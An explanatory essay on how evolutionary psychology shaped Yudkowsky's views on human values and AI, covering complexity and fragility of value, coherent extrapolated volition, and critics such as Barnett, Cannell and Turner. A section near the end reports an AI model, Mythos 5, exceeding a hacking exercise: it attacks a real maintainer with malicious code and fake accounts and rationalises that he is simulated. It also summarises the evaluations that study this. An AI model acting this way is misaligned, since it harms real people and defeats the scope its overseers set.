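# Evolutionary psychology in rationalist thinking about human values and AI

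## What did Eliezer Yudkowsky take from evolutionary psychology?

Evolutionary psychology studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Researchers ask which problems of survival and reproduction human ancestors faced repeatedly, and what mental mechanisms would have solved them. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides set out the best-known version of the field in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), a chapter in the book *The Adapted Mind*.

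Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, built on that chapter. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, several hundred blog essays on reasoning, science, ethics and AI. Their readers, first at the blog Overcoming Bias and then at the site LessWrong, formed the rationalist community. Its members want to correct errors in human thinking, and many also fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Evolution matters to both concerns. The community's own summary of the subject, GreaterWrong's *Evolutionary Psychology*, describes evolution as an "idiot designer" whose clumsy work accounts for many human mistakes.

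Yudkowsky took three ideas from Tooby and Cosmides: that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue reproduction as such, that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species, and that the mind does not begin as a blank slate.

### Adaptations and fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, define an adaptation as an inherited characteristic that became established because, in a stable environment, it helped its bearer or the bearer's relatives reproduce. The definition includes relatives because they are more likely than strangers to carry the same genes, so a gene can spread by helping them reproduce, as well as by helping its bearer. Inclusive genetic fitness counts a gene's effects on the reproduction of both the bearer and the bearer's relatives.

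The biologist William Hamilton put the trade-off into a formula in 1964. A gene for helping a relative spreads when *rB > C*, where *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, *C* is the number the helper loses, and *r* is the chance that the two share the gene by descent. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than two offspring for each one the helper loses.

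Tooby and Cosmides think organisms behave as they do because of mechanisms that selection left behind by acting on their ancestors, not because they are trying to raise their inclusive fitness. Their example is a woman salting her eggs. They think the useful question is what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, when humans lived by hunting and gathering. They consider it unproductive to ask how the salt increases her fitness. Some mental mechanisms do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but Tooby and Cosmides say that none has fitness itself as a goal.

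Yudkowsky opens his essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* with Tooby and Cosmides's conclusion, nearly word for word, that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. He applies it to sugar. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat helped people find scarce calories. Today the same taste draws them to ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than any food their ancestors ate. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes, he argues, would not eat a cookie unless they were starving.

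Yudkowsky compares the taste bud to a Phillips-head screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw. The screwdriver's purpose existed only in its designer's mind, and taste buds had no designer. They came from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Because "purpose" can refer to several things, Yudkowsky separates the history that produced the taste bud from the mechanism itself (a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry) and from its effects today, which can include getting fat and having fewer children. He treats what chocolate should mean to a person as a separate question for moral philosophy.

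The experiment he most admires on this point is a 1989 Canadian study of grief by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang. He describes it in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* (2009), citing Robert Wright's book *The Moral Animal* as his source. The researchers asked adults to imagine the deaths of children of various ages and judge which would hurt a parent most. Imagined grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence, then fell. Reproductive potential, the number of offspring a person can still expect to have, follows a similar course. It rises through childhood as the risk of dying before having children falls, then drops as the fertile years pass.

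The grief curve correlated at 0.64 with reproductive potential in modern Canada and at 0.92 with reproductive potential among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Yudkowsky reasons that if parents were keeping track of future grandchildren, even unconsciously, their grief would follow Canadian conditions. Because it fits !Kung conditions better, he concludes that grief is an old adaptation that still operates although conditions have changed, and that parents care about children for their own sake.

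He admits that the subjects only imagined grief and were not necessarily parents, that luck may have raised the figure, and that the !Kung may not be typical of ancestral hunter-gatherers. He reasonably answers the first point by arguing that anticipated grief is what makes a parent guard a child, so it is what selection would have shaped.

The statistics are weaker than Yudkowsky acknowledges. He cites a sample of 221 people, but the correlation compares two curves at ten ages, so it rests on ten points. Any two smooth curves that rise and fall at about the same age will also correlate strongly, whatever the cause. And grief that ignores modern birth rates could still respond to other signs of a child's prospects, such as health, as Yudkowsky accepted in the discussion under his post. The study illustrates the distinction between adaptations and fitness well but is weak evidence for it.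 The distinction doesn't depend on the study, since people who use contraception, an example also given on GreaterWrong, show the same gap without any statistics.

### Why complex machinery has to be universal

A complex adaptation is one that works only when many genes are present together. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) imagines a simplified eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene is independently present in 20% of the population, the chance that a newborn has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125.

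A person with the lens gene benefits from it only if they also have the other four genes. If 20% of people carry each gene, the chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, so selection barely favours the lens gene and it is unlikely to spread. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky uses six genes at 10% each, so a complete set occurs once in a million births. But if five genes are each at 99%, about 95% of newborns have the whole eye.

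Evolution gets around this problem by building complex adaptations, such as eyes, one gene at a time. Gene A is useful alone, so it spreads to nearly everyone. Once A is common, gene B, which depends on A, benefits almost everyone who carries it, so B spreads too. When C and D also depend on A, A becomes hard to change, because even a better version might stop the genes that rely on it from working. By the time an adaptation involves dozens of genes, every member of the species has some version of it, except the few in whom a mutation has disabled it.

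Tooby and Cosmides had made this argument in their 1990 paper to resolve a puzzle in personality psychology. Geneticists had found so much variation between individuals that there seemed to be no room for a common human nature. Tooby and Cosmides answered that sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a complex mental mechanism depended on genes that varied from person to person, the reshuffling would keep breaking it up. They concluded that inherited differences in personality are mostly differences of degree within shared mechanisms. Many are random effects of mutation, or side effects of selection for biochemical variety, which protects against parasites. The same mechanisms can still produce very different people in different circumstances.

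Yudkowsky calls the general conclusion the "psychological unity of humankind". He argues that because the brain consists of complex adaptations, its basic design must be the same in everyone. On this view, Einstein's brain had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's, and a lucky run of small variations set him apart. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes humour, storytelling, promises and sexual jealousy. He also cites facial expressions of emotion, which he takes to be the same in every known culture. He allows one exception, for sex differences. Both sexes persist because neither can replace the other, so selection can give them different emotional makeups where it pulls them in opposite directions. Commenters on the post added that selection can also preserve variants that do well only while they are rare.

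Yudkowsky's argument that all humans share the same mental machinery depends on their common gene pool, so it gives no reason to expect joy or anger in a mind that came from anywhere else. But because everyone shares the machinery, he argues, people stop noticing it and assume that any mind will have it. Screenwriters, for example, give an AI a cool manner until the strain becomes too much, and then it gets angry and shows a human angry face.

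### The blank slate and "physics envy"

Social scientists had long agreed that infants everywhere are born with much the same mental endowment. Tooby and Cosmides keep this belief unchanged but reject the rest of what they call the Standard Social Science Model, the assumptions they find behind a century of anthropology, sociology and psychology.

They attribute the following reasoning to the model. Infants are the same everywhere, but adults differ greatly between societies. A constant cannot explain a variable, so human nature cannot explain the differences. The complex organisation of an adult mind is missing in the infant but present in the surrounding society, so it must come from society. Culture therefore shapes the individual, and only earlier culture explains culture. Psychology can then study only a general capacity to learn, which must work equally well for any content.

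Tooby and Cosmides object that this view misunderstands how nature and nurture are related, that natural selection could not have produced such a content-free mind, and that such a mind could not do what people do every day. Their main example is vision. The light an object reflects changes so much between noon and dusk that seeing it as the same colour takes specialised machinery, which works only because it has built-in assumptions about the world. They expect choosing a mate, learning a language and cooperating to need such machinery too. They see culture as what many of these mechanisms produce when people live in groups.

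Critics call the Standard Social Science Model a caricature. The philosopher Robert Richardson argued in 2007 that Tooby and Cosmides offer a false choice between their own view and one that nobody could defend. Tooby and Cosmides report that the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had dismissed the blank slate as a straw man before the model had its name. They answer that Geertz merely replaced the slate with a general-purpose computer that gets all its programs from culture. They also admit to "doing violence" to real differences among the scholars they group together.

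In her 1999 review *Can Evolution Explain How the Mind Works?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell concludes that each side misdescribed the other. But she names two prominent people who held the general-purpose view in the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Both were founders of AI research, so leading AI researchers did hold the view that evolutionary psychologists criticized, though anthropologists may not have.

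Yudkowsky applied evolutionary psychology to AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, published online in 2002 and in print in 2007 in the volume *Artificial General Intelligence*. He places his account of intelligence within Tooby and Cosmides's framework and says that AI research suffers from blank-slate ideas absorbed from the Standard Social Science Model. He calls the worst symptom "physics envy", the search for one simple process that will explain all of intelligence. Tooby and Cosmides had already complained that psychologists wanted as few principles as possible, "as in physics". Yudkowsky quotes their argument that this is the wrong ideal for living things, because studying an organism is more like reverse engineering and evolution has no tendency to build designs on simple, general principles.

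Yudkowsky argues that physics envy led AI researchers to treat each new method as a theory of everything, and to drop it when it fell short. He cites EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Later projects could have reused its techniques, but researchers treated it as a failed hypothesis. He also warns against leaving out parts of the human design that look dispensable. For example, evidence from brain injuries suggests that the brain's machinery for recognising faces, which may seem dispensable, also handles other kinds of fine visual expertise.

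The paper has aged badly as advice on building AI. Yudkowsky lists neural networks among the tools that researchers liked because they did not need complexity built in, and he denies that such tools could replace a full design. Neural networks trained on very large amounts of data have since become the main route to capable AI. Whether their success also counts against his picture of the human brain is a separate dispute.

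### Where he left Tooby and Cosmides behind

Yudkowsky never accepted all of Tooby and Cosmides's view. In the comments on one of his essays on evolution, a reader asked whether they were right about how far specialised modules dominate human intelligence. He answered that they were "righter" than the model they attacked but had "swung the pendulum slightly too far in the new direction". Compared with chimpanzees, humans can learn far more tasks that their ancestors never faced, and he argued that no number of modules for particular ancestral tasks could explain this. He thinks the brain is modular in a different sense, with its main parts being components such as memory and category formation that serve every task, much as the heart pumps blood whatever the body is doing. He called the 2002 paper an incomplete reply to Tooby and Cosmides on this point.

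He later made a larger change and stopped using the human mind as his starting point for thinking about AI, as he recounts in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. When the draft of the 2002 paper went online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that its plan for AI looked much like its description of human thought. Yudkowsky replied that people could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build one. Looking back, he calls this an excuse and compares it to assuming that a flying machine needs feathers because you don't understand flight.

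He changed his mind because of a science fiction story he was trying to write. Its plot depended on an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He already knew of two processes that produce improbable results, human intelligence and natural selection, but had treated them as opposites. The third example helped him see what they had in common. He called each an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". An AI of this kind has a model linking actions to outcomes and a rule for scoring those outcomes, called a utility function, and it steers towards whatever scores highest. The rule could be anything and need not involve human psychology.

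With that in mind, Yudkowsky re-examined the goal system he had designed for an AI in 1997. He saw that, to the extent the design was coherent, an AI built on it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about this after the 2002 draft and before the essays on sugar, unity and grief. By the time he wrote those essays, he was using evolutionary psychology to explain how humans came to want what they want, rather than as a guide to how an AI should work. His November 2007 essay "Thou Art Godshatter" is also about the origin of human wants.

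## Why would evolved desires make human values hard to specify?

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why natural selection, which favours genes only for how many copies they leave, produced people who want so many other things. Selection favours even survival only when it helps reproduction. Steel skin might keep an animal alive longer, but if it reduced the animal's reproductive capacity by 1%, selection would work against it.

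Yudkowsky first describes the creature an engineer might have built, which he thinks is possible in principle. Its only goal is inclusive genetic fitness, and it works out everything else by reasoning. It eats because it knows that starving animals have no offspring. It needs no separate curiosity drive, since it would explore as soon as it knew that exploring animals leave more descendants.

An animal that set out to maximise its fitness would do badly unless it understood natural selection and the causes of reproductive success. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out many of those causes only in the last hundred years. Selection couldn't have supplied this knowledge through genes, because that would have meant redesigning the brain all at once.

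For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards. An animal that likes the taste of sugar will eat it in autumn without needing to foresee that the sugar will become fat, that the fat will get the animal through the winter, and that it will then mate in spring and have young in summer. The reward comes soon enough after eating for the animal to learn from it. Animals evolved similar rewards for building nests, scaring off rivals, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

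When human ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get what their brains already found rewarding. This took a much smaller change than building a new brain around reproductive fitness would have. People therefore want food, sex, status, music and their children's safety for their own sake. Yudkowsky says the single goal of fitness splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". He is glad it did, because he sees no point in filling the galaxies with efficient replicators.

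### From many desires to complex values

Yudkowsky's next claim is that nobody can compress what people care about into a short rule. In *Complexity of value* (2016), he imagines someone writing an AI that has to act well without learning anything more from humans. He argues that its preferences would need to contain a large amount of information. The measure he has in mind is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output:

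*K(V)* = the smallest length of any program *p* that outputs *V*

*V* stands for all the judgements a person would make about which outcomes are better. "Make people happy" is short in English only because the listener already knows what people and happiness are, whereas a program that specifies *V* has to define both.

The evolutionary story removes one reason to expect *K(V)* to be small, namely that selection has a simple criterion, but it doesn't show that *K(V)* is large. All those rewards might feed into a single signal, such as pleasure, and people might want only that. A long, messy history can also have a simple product, such as a round pebble. The genome limits how much selection could have written into human motivation directly. Its three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with motivation. That still leaves a wide range of possible complexity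 between a one-line rule and a complete description of a brain.

Yudkowsky therefore also relies on the failure of attempts to reduce human values to one principle, usually happiness. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then basing the goals of more intelligent machines on that recognition. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by then the recognition would be more accurate than a person's, so it wouldn't mistake smiley faces for human happiness. Yudkowsky discusses the exchange in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) and concludes that an AI would need to learn human values in detail and inherit them.

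Even if Hibbard was right and the machine could recognise real happiness perfectly, it could still maximise happiness by acting on brains directly and keeping everyone in permanent bliss. Most people want more than that, such as actual friends and not just the feeling of having them. A machine with little power might promote friendship and freedom because they tend to make people happy, but a machine that could adjust brains would no longer need to. A hedonist may reply that people are wrong to want anything besides happiness, but the hedonist still accepts that people do want other things, which is all that complexity of value requires.

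Failed attempts to specify human values can't rule out a short rule that nobody has thought of. They are still stronger evidence of the difficulty than the evolutionary account, which mainly helps by explaining why the attempts keep failing.

Human values are hard to specify partly because people share so many of them that they rarely need to state them. Suppose a woman asks a friend to buy her a bicycle. She tells him her height and what she can spend. She doesn't say that the bicycle should have brakes, that he shouldn't steal it, or that he shouldn't spend a year looking for the best bargain. He fills in the rest because he has nearly the same mental machinery as she does (the psychological unity described earlier) and much the same culture. If they disagree, it will be about something like the colour. Because people talk about the few points on which they differ, those points can seem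 to be all there is to specify. An AI that lacked the shared background would need that spelled out as well.

### What happens when one value is missing

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a few mistakes in a specification of human values can ruin it, unlike a few wrong pixels in a photograph. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to revise their morals.

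Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything, and an AI that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether the last is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage.

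Some readers replied that any capable agent would get bored, because one that never tries anything new misses better options. Yudkowsky answers with a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try several, then stick with one once she is fairly sure it pays best. He argues that most possible agents would stop exploring at that point, whereas people want novelty even when they have nothing more to learn.

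Whether losing one value ruins everything depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten valuable features, and an AI divides one unit of resources equally among nine of them because its designers forgot the tenth. If the future's worth is the product of the ten amounts, it falls to zero. If each feature contributes separately, with diminishing returns, the loss can be small. For example, if worth is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, forgetting one feature lowers it from √10, or about 3.16, to 3, a loss of 5%. Consciousness is plausibly a multiplying factor, since a universe with nobody in it may have no value at all, while humour plausibly contributes separately. Yudkowsky says only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, and he doesn't show that a typical mistake would have that effect.

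The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more general version in 2024. In his version, value fragility is the claim that if two agents' values differ slightly, even after each has thought those values through, a future optimised very intensely for one will by default be worth little to the other. Carlsmith does not endorse this outright, and asks for more rigorous work on when it holds. He thinks the intensity matters, because people who disagree about ethics often want the same things in ordinary circumstances, and their preferences diverge widely only under extreme optimisation. He also warns that an AI that wants paperclips, the usual example of what a misaligned AI might want, has values that differ from human values by much more than "slightly". An AI with a somewhat distorted idea of honesty or helpfulness is a harder case to judge.

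This version applies to humans as well as AI. If it is true, and if people would still disagree after reflection, each person should expect little from a future optimised for someone else. The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar point as an objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), written on the day they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that their reasoning applies to any descendants changed by selection or training. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, and minds with anything of value in them are rare, people should fear their own distant descendants as much as AI.

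Some people replied to Hanson that AI will change faster, and he answered that human culture also changes values fast. Others replied that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, but he saw much less difference than they did. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares play down cultural change because they think culture matters little compared with DNA.

Yudkowsky expects the shared mental machinery of humans to change only over many generations. Grandchildren may shock their grandparents, but he expects them to get bored, love their friends and be conscious. The future he hopes for in *Value is Fragile* is full of strange beings with incomprehensible aims, so he isn't asking for today's opinions to last. In 2009 he wrote that evolved aliens would probably have something like pleasure and pain and might well have boredom, but he thought an AI was less likely to have either.

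So if the shared machinery is as rich and stable as Yudkowsky thinks, the original argument gives no reason to fear ordinary change between generations. Hanson's objection is much stronger if culture builds much of what people value. It is also stronger for descendants who edit their own brains, since they could remove boredom as easily as a programmer could forget to include it in an AI. Carlsmith's version is more vulnerable to the objection than Yudkowsky's, because under it even small differences between humans could be ruinous. Ordinary generations are protected in that version because none has been able to optimise the whole future for its own values.

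### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a way around the problem of writing values down, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Designers would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, instead of giving it a list of human values.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew that, he would ask for B, so the AI should give him B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way, going far beyond correcting simple mistakes of fact. It would act only where the results agreed, or "cohered".

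The complexity of value thesis is compatible with such a scheme, because it concerns only an AI that cannot study humans further. Instructions for finding out what people want could be much shorter than a description of everything they want. But they would still have to define what counts as a person's wish, and distinguish changes that give a person more knowledge from changes that make them someone else. The scheme also requires people's extrapolated wishes to agree often enough for the AI to do anything. Psychological unity is a reason to hope they would, though people with the same emotions can still oppose each other.

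If people knew more, they would also know where their values came from. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on values because of their origins, and Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider what such arguments mean for AI. Yudkowsky is untroubled by them in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He grants that people's distaste for evolution's single goal is itself a product of evolution, and asks "So what?" An extrapolated humanity might be more troubled than he is by the origins of its values.

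In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, proposed an alternative that would base an AI's learning of human values on evolutionary psychology. The science of how people came to have their values would then help identify what those values are.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Language models, which learn by predicting large amounts of text, seem to have picked up much of what Yudkowsky thought was hard to write down. Barnett (2023), writing about OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether this should make people less worried.

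Barnett starts from "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay in which Yudkowsky imagines someone wishing for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. The wish comes true when she is thrown out. GPT-4 would not make that mistake, since it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant, even when they worded things loosely. Barnett argues that people could ask a later model of this kind how good an outcome is and use its answers as an "adequate 'human value function'", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. Complexity of value would then mean only that an AI has to learn values, because nobody can program them in by hand.

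He reports that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that the hard part was getting a capable AI to care about human values, and that they never doubted it would understand them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda illustrates this with evolution. People who learn that sex evolved for reproduction don't start to object to contraception, because understanding the process that made them doesn't make them feel a need to serve its "purpose".

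Barnett accepts the difference between knowing human values and caring about them, and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. He objects that MIRI had called both problems hard, and he has good evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". A page on Arbital, a site to which Yudkowsky contributed, said that as of 2017 no formal proposal for a function that could learn human values had survived criticism. Bensinger has also said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett is right that getting an AI to know human values now looks easier than MIRI had suggested.

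A model that judges as well as an ordinary person makes human values easier to specify, but how much easier depends on how people use its answers. It could be very useful for checking plans that other people or machines suggest. It is riskier as the target of a powerful optimiser, which would search for whatever scores highest, including cases the model misjudges. Yudkowsky made this objection to Hibbard, and it still applies to a much better judge. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement. He may be right for an AI of modest power, but the argument that human values are fragile was about extreme optimisation.

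An incident in July 2026 makes it possible to test whether an AI that knows what people value also cares about it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concentrates on the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

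Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the model submitted the code. They edited the model's summary of its work so far, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task. After about four insertions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

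Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

This is good evidence that a model can give the right moral answer without acting on it. But Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, so it did not simply know the truth and ignore it. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated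 reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. A separate incident that Anthropic investigated is closer to knowing without caring, because Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm after researchers made the situation clearer, and still took offensive actions.

The motivated reasoning is also a problem for Barnett's proposal, which depends on getting an honest judgement from a model when asked. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it got further into the task, although the evidence had not changed. A model may be a poor judge of a task it is in the middle of, and another model with no stake in the outcome might do better.

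When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 statements, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than information about who would get hurt had. This fits Barnett's observation that models usually follow instructions, but it gives little reason to think that a model will avoid a harm nobody has thought to forbid.

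Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5. But the two newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement would remain without that suspicion.

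## Does the argument rest on a sound picture of the human mind?

Tooby and Cosmides's best-known evidence for specialised mental mechanisms comes from a four-card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s to test logical reasoning. People read a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and choose which cards to turn over to see whether anyone has broken it.

*Evolutionary Psychology: A Primer* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1993) describes a task in which people check the rule that anyone who goes into Boston takes the subway. Each of four cards stands for one person, with the destination on one side and the means of transport on the other. The visible sides read Boston, Arlington, subway and cab, and people choose which cards to turn over to see whether anyone broke the rule. Only a person who went to Boston some other way breaks it, so the right cards are Boston and cab. Fewer than 25%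 of people choose them, and training in logic barely helps.

Cosmides changed the subject of the rule but kept its form. In one version, a man may eat cassava root only if he has a tattoo on his chest. With this rule, 65–80% of people pick the right cards, the man eating cassava and the man with no tattoo, even though the custom is strange to them. Cosmides argues that exchange between people can't last unless they can spot cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions, so selection would have favoured a mechanism for detecting them.

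Her most striking result involves a rule for which testing the logic and catching a cheat require turning different cards. Suppose the rule is that if Ann gives Ben $100, Ben gives Ann his watch, and the task is to check whether Ann cheated. Logically, the cards to turn are "Ann paid" and "Ben kept his watch". People instead choose "Ben gave his watch" and "Ann did not pay", which could reveal that Ann cheated but could not show that the rule, read literally, was false.

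The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Evolutionary Psychology: The Burdens of Proof* (1999) that these experiments don't rule out the main rival explanation. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people learn general rules about permission and obligation from everyday life. Someone who has learned how permissions work will also do well on a rule about cassava and tattoos, or about alcohol and age. Cheng and Richard Nisbett had predicted that people would follow such rules even where the rules depart from formal logic.

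Cosmides replied that people do well only when the rule exchanges a benefit for a cost. But she counted meeting any requirement as a cost, which turns nearly every permission into a social contract. Lloyd's counterexample is a rule that people may donate blood if they are HIV-negative, a condition that costs the donor nothing. Cosmides also argued that natural selection would have produced specialised mechanisms rather than general ones. Lloyd objects that this assumes much of what the experiments were supposed to establish.

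Cosmides and Tooby found the same pattern in Europe, the United States and Hong Kong, and among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Western schooling is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but children everywhere can learn about permissions and exchanges. In 2010 Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby presented evidence that people detect deliberate cheats but not innocent mistakes, and that the skill doesn't extend to social norms in general. This makes a broad rule about permissions a less plausible explanation than it was when Lloyd wrote, though it doesn't show that the narrower skill is inherited.

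Pietraszewski and Wertz (2022) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that much of the wider dispute about mental modules is a misunderstanding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" for processes that run automatically and are closed off from the rest of a person's thinking, while evolutionary psychologists use it for any mechanism with a specialised function. Pietraszewski and Wertz say Fodor described the mind as a person who attends, remembers and decides, with modules as the parts outside that person's control. Evolutionary psychologists describe it as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, with no inner person for a module to be separate from. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare the two descriptions to describing vanilla ice cream by its taste or by its chemistry.

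Much of the argument was indeed about a word, but dropping the word doesn't explain how the specialised mechanisms arise. Skilled readers, for example, have mental machinery specialised for reading, which natural selection can't have built because writing is too recent. So a mind full of specialised parts could have acquired many of them by learning.

### The brain as a general learner

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell defends a picture of the mind close to the one Tooby and Cosmides attacked. He thinks people inherit a learning and reward system, a rough layout for the brain, and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn all their other significant mental skills.

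Cannell's evidence includes experiments in which scientists rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to brain regions that normally handle hearing, and those regions learned to process vision. In blind people who navigate by echoes, regions that normally handle sight can learn to interpret the echoes. Readers objected that these regions perform the new task less well than the regions that normally do it, and that damage to particular regions can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Cannell answered that damage to a region also destroys whatever it has learned, so the injuries fit both views. The weaker performance of rewired regions is better evidence that brain regions aren't interchangeable, though it is compatible with a great deal of learning.

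In a later comment on LessWrong, Cannell called the Sequences "tragically flawed". He admired the writing but thought Yudkowsky had taken a mistaken view of the brain from Tooby and Cosmides, and that the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) had vindicated the general-learning view. Another reader asked which essay depended on the mistake. Cannell cited the passage on "physics envy" from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the quotation that opens *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, and *Value is Fragile*. The reader replied that Cannell was tracing an influence and had not refuted anything in the essays.

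Cannell is right about the 2002 paper, which treated the search for a simple learning process as a mistake. But the reader is right about the essay on adaptations, because people eat ice cream that does nothing for their fitness whether they inherited a desire for it or learned one from an inherited liking for sugar. *Thou Art Godshatter* is closer to Cannell's picture than he allows, since Yudkowsky describes animals learning from rewards and human planning growing out of that system. The argument in *Value is Fragile* depends on human values being complicated, but learning could have made them so.

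Deep learning also proves less about brains than Cannell suggests. It shows that fairly general methods can learn vision and language without programmers building in most of the content, which removes a major reason to think brains must inherit that content. But two systems can acquire the same skill in different ways. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, which may mean that the child starts with more built in.

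### How genes could shape values

If people learn most of their concepts, it is unclear how genes could make them care about the things those concepts describe. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) uses the fear of death as an example. A child forms the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that encode it probably differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify a circuit that connects those neurons to fear.

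Because the nerves of the senses are in predictable places, genes could build a circuit that detects a cute face from signals in the eye and releases a reward. Turner thinks they can't directly build one that detects thoughts about family, social status or death. He thinks the same is true of a circuit that notices when someone seems to be running a scam and makes a person want to punish them, which is close to the mechanism Cosmides proposed.

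The problem could be avoided if concepts formed in roughly the same place in everyone. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different brain layouts but still care about other people. He put the chance that genes directly access several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

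Commenters suggested ways genes could access learned concepts indirectly. A newly hatched gosling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother. A crude inherited detector starts the attraction, and learning then ties it to a particular animal. Another commenter pointed out that systems for regulating hunger and other internal states evolved long before large brains. A brain that learns to predict those states can come to want food without a gene specifying the concept of food. These are good reasons to read Turner's "inaccessible" as "not directly accessible".

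Turner and his fellow AI researcher Quintin Pope based shard theory, their account of human values, on this picture. They hold that simple inherited rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that came just before them. Over time this produces many learned tendencies, or "shards", each active in the situations that formed it. A child who likes sweet drinks first learns to reach for juice in view, then to look for it in the fridge, and later to plan a trip to the shop. Friendship and honesty could grow in the same way from social rewards.

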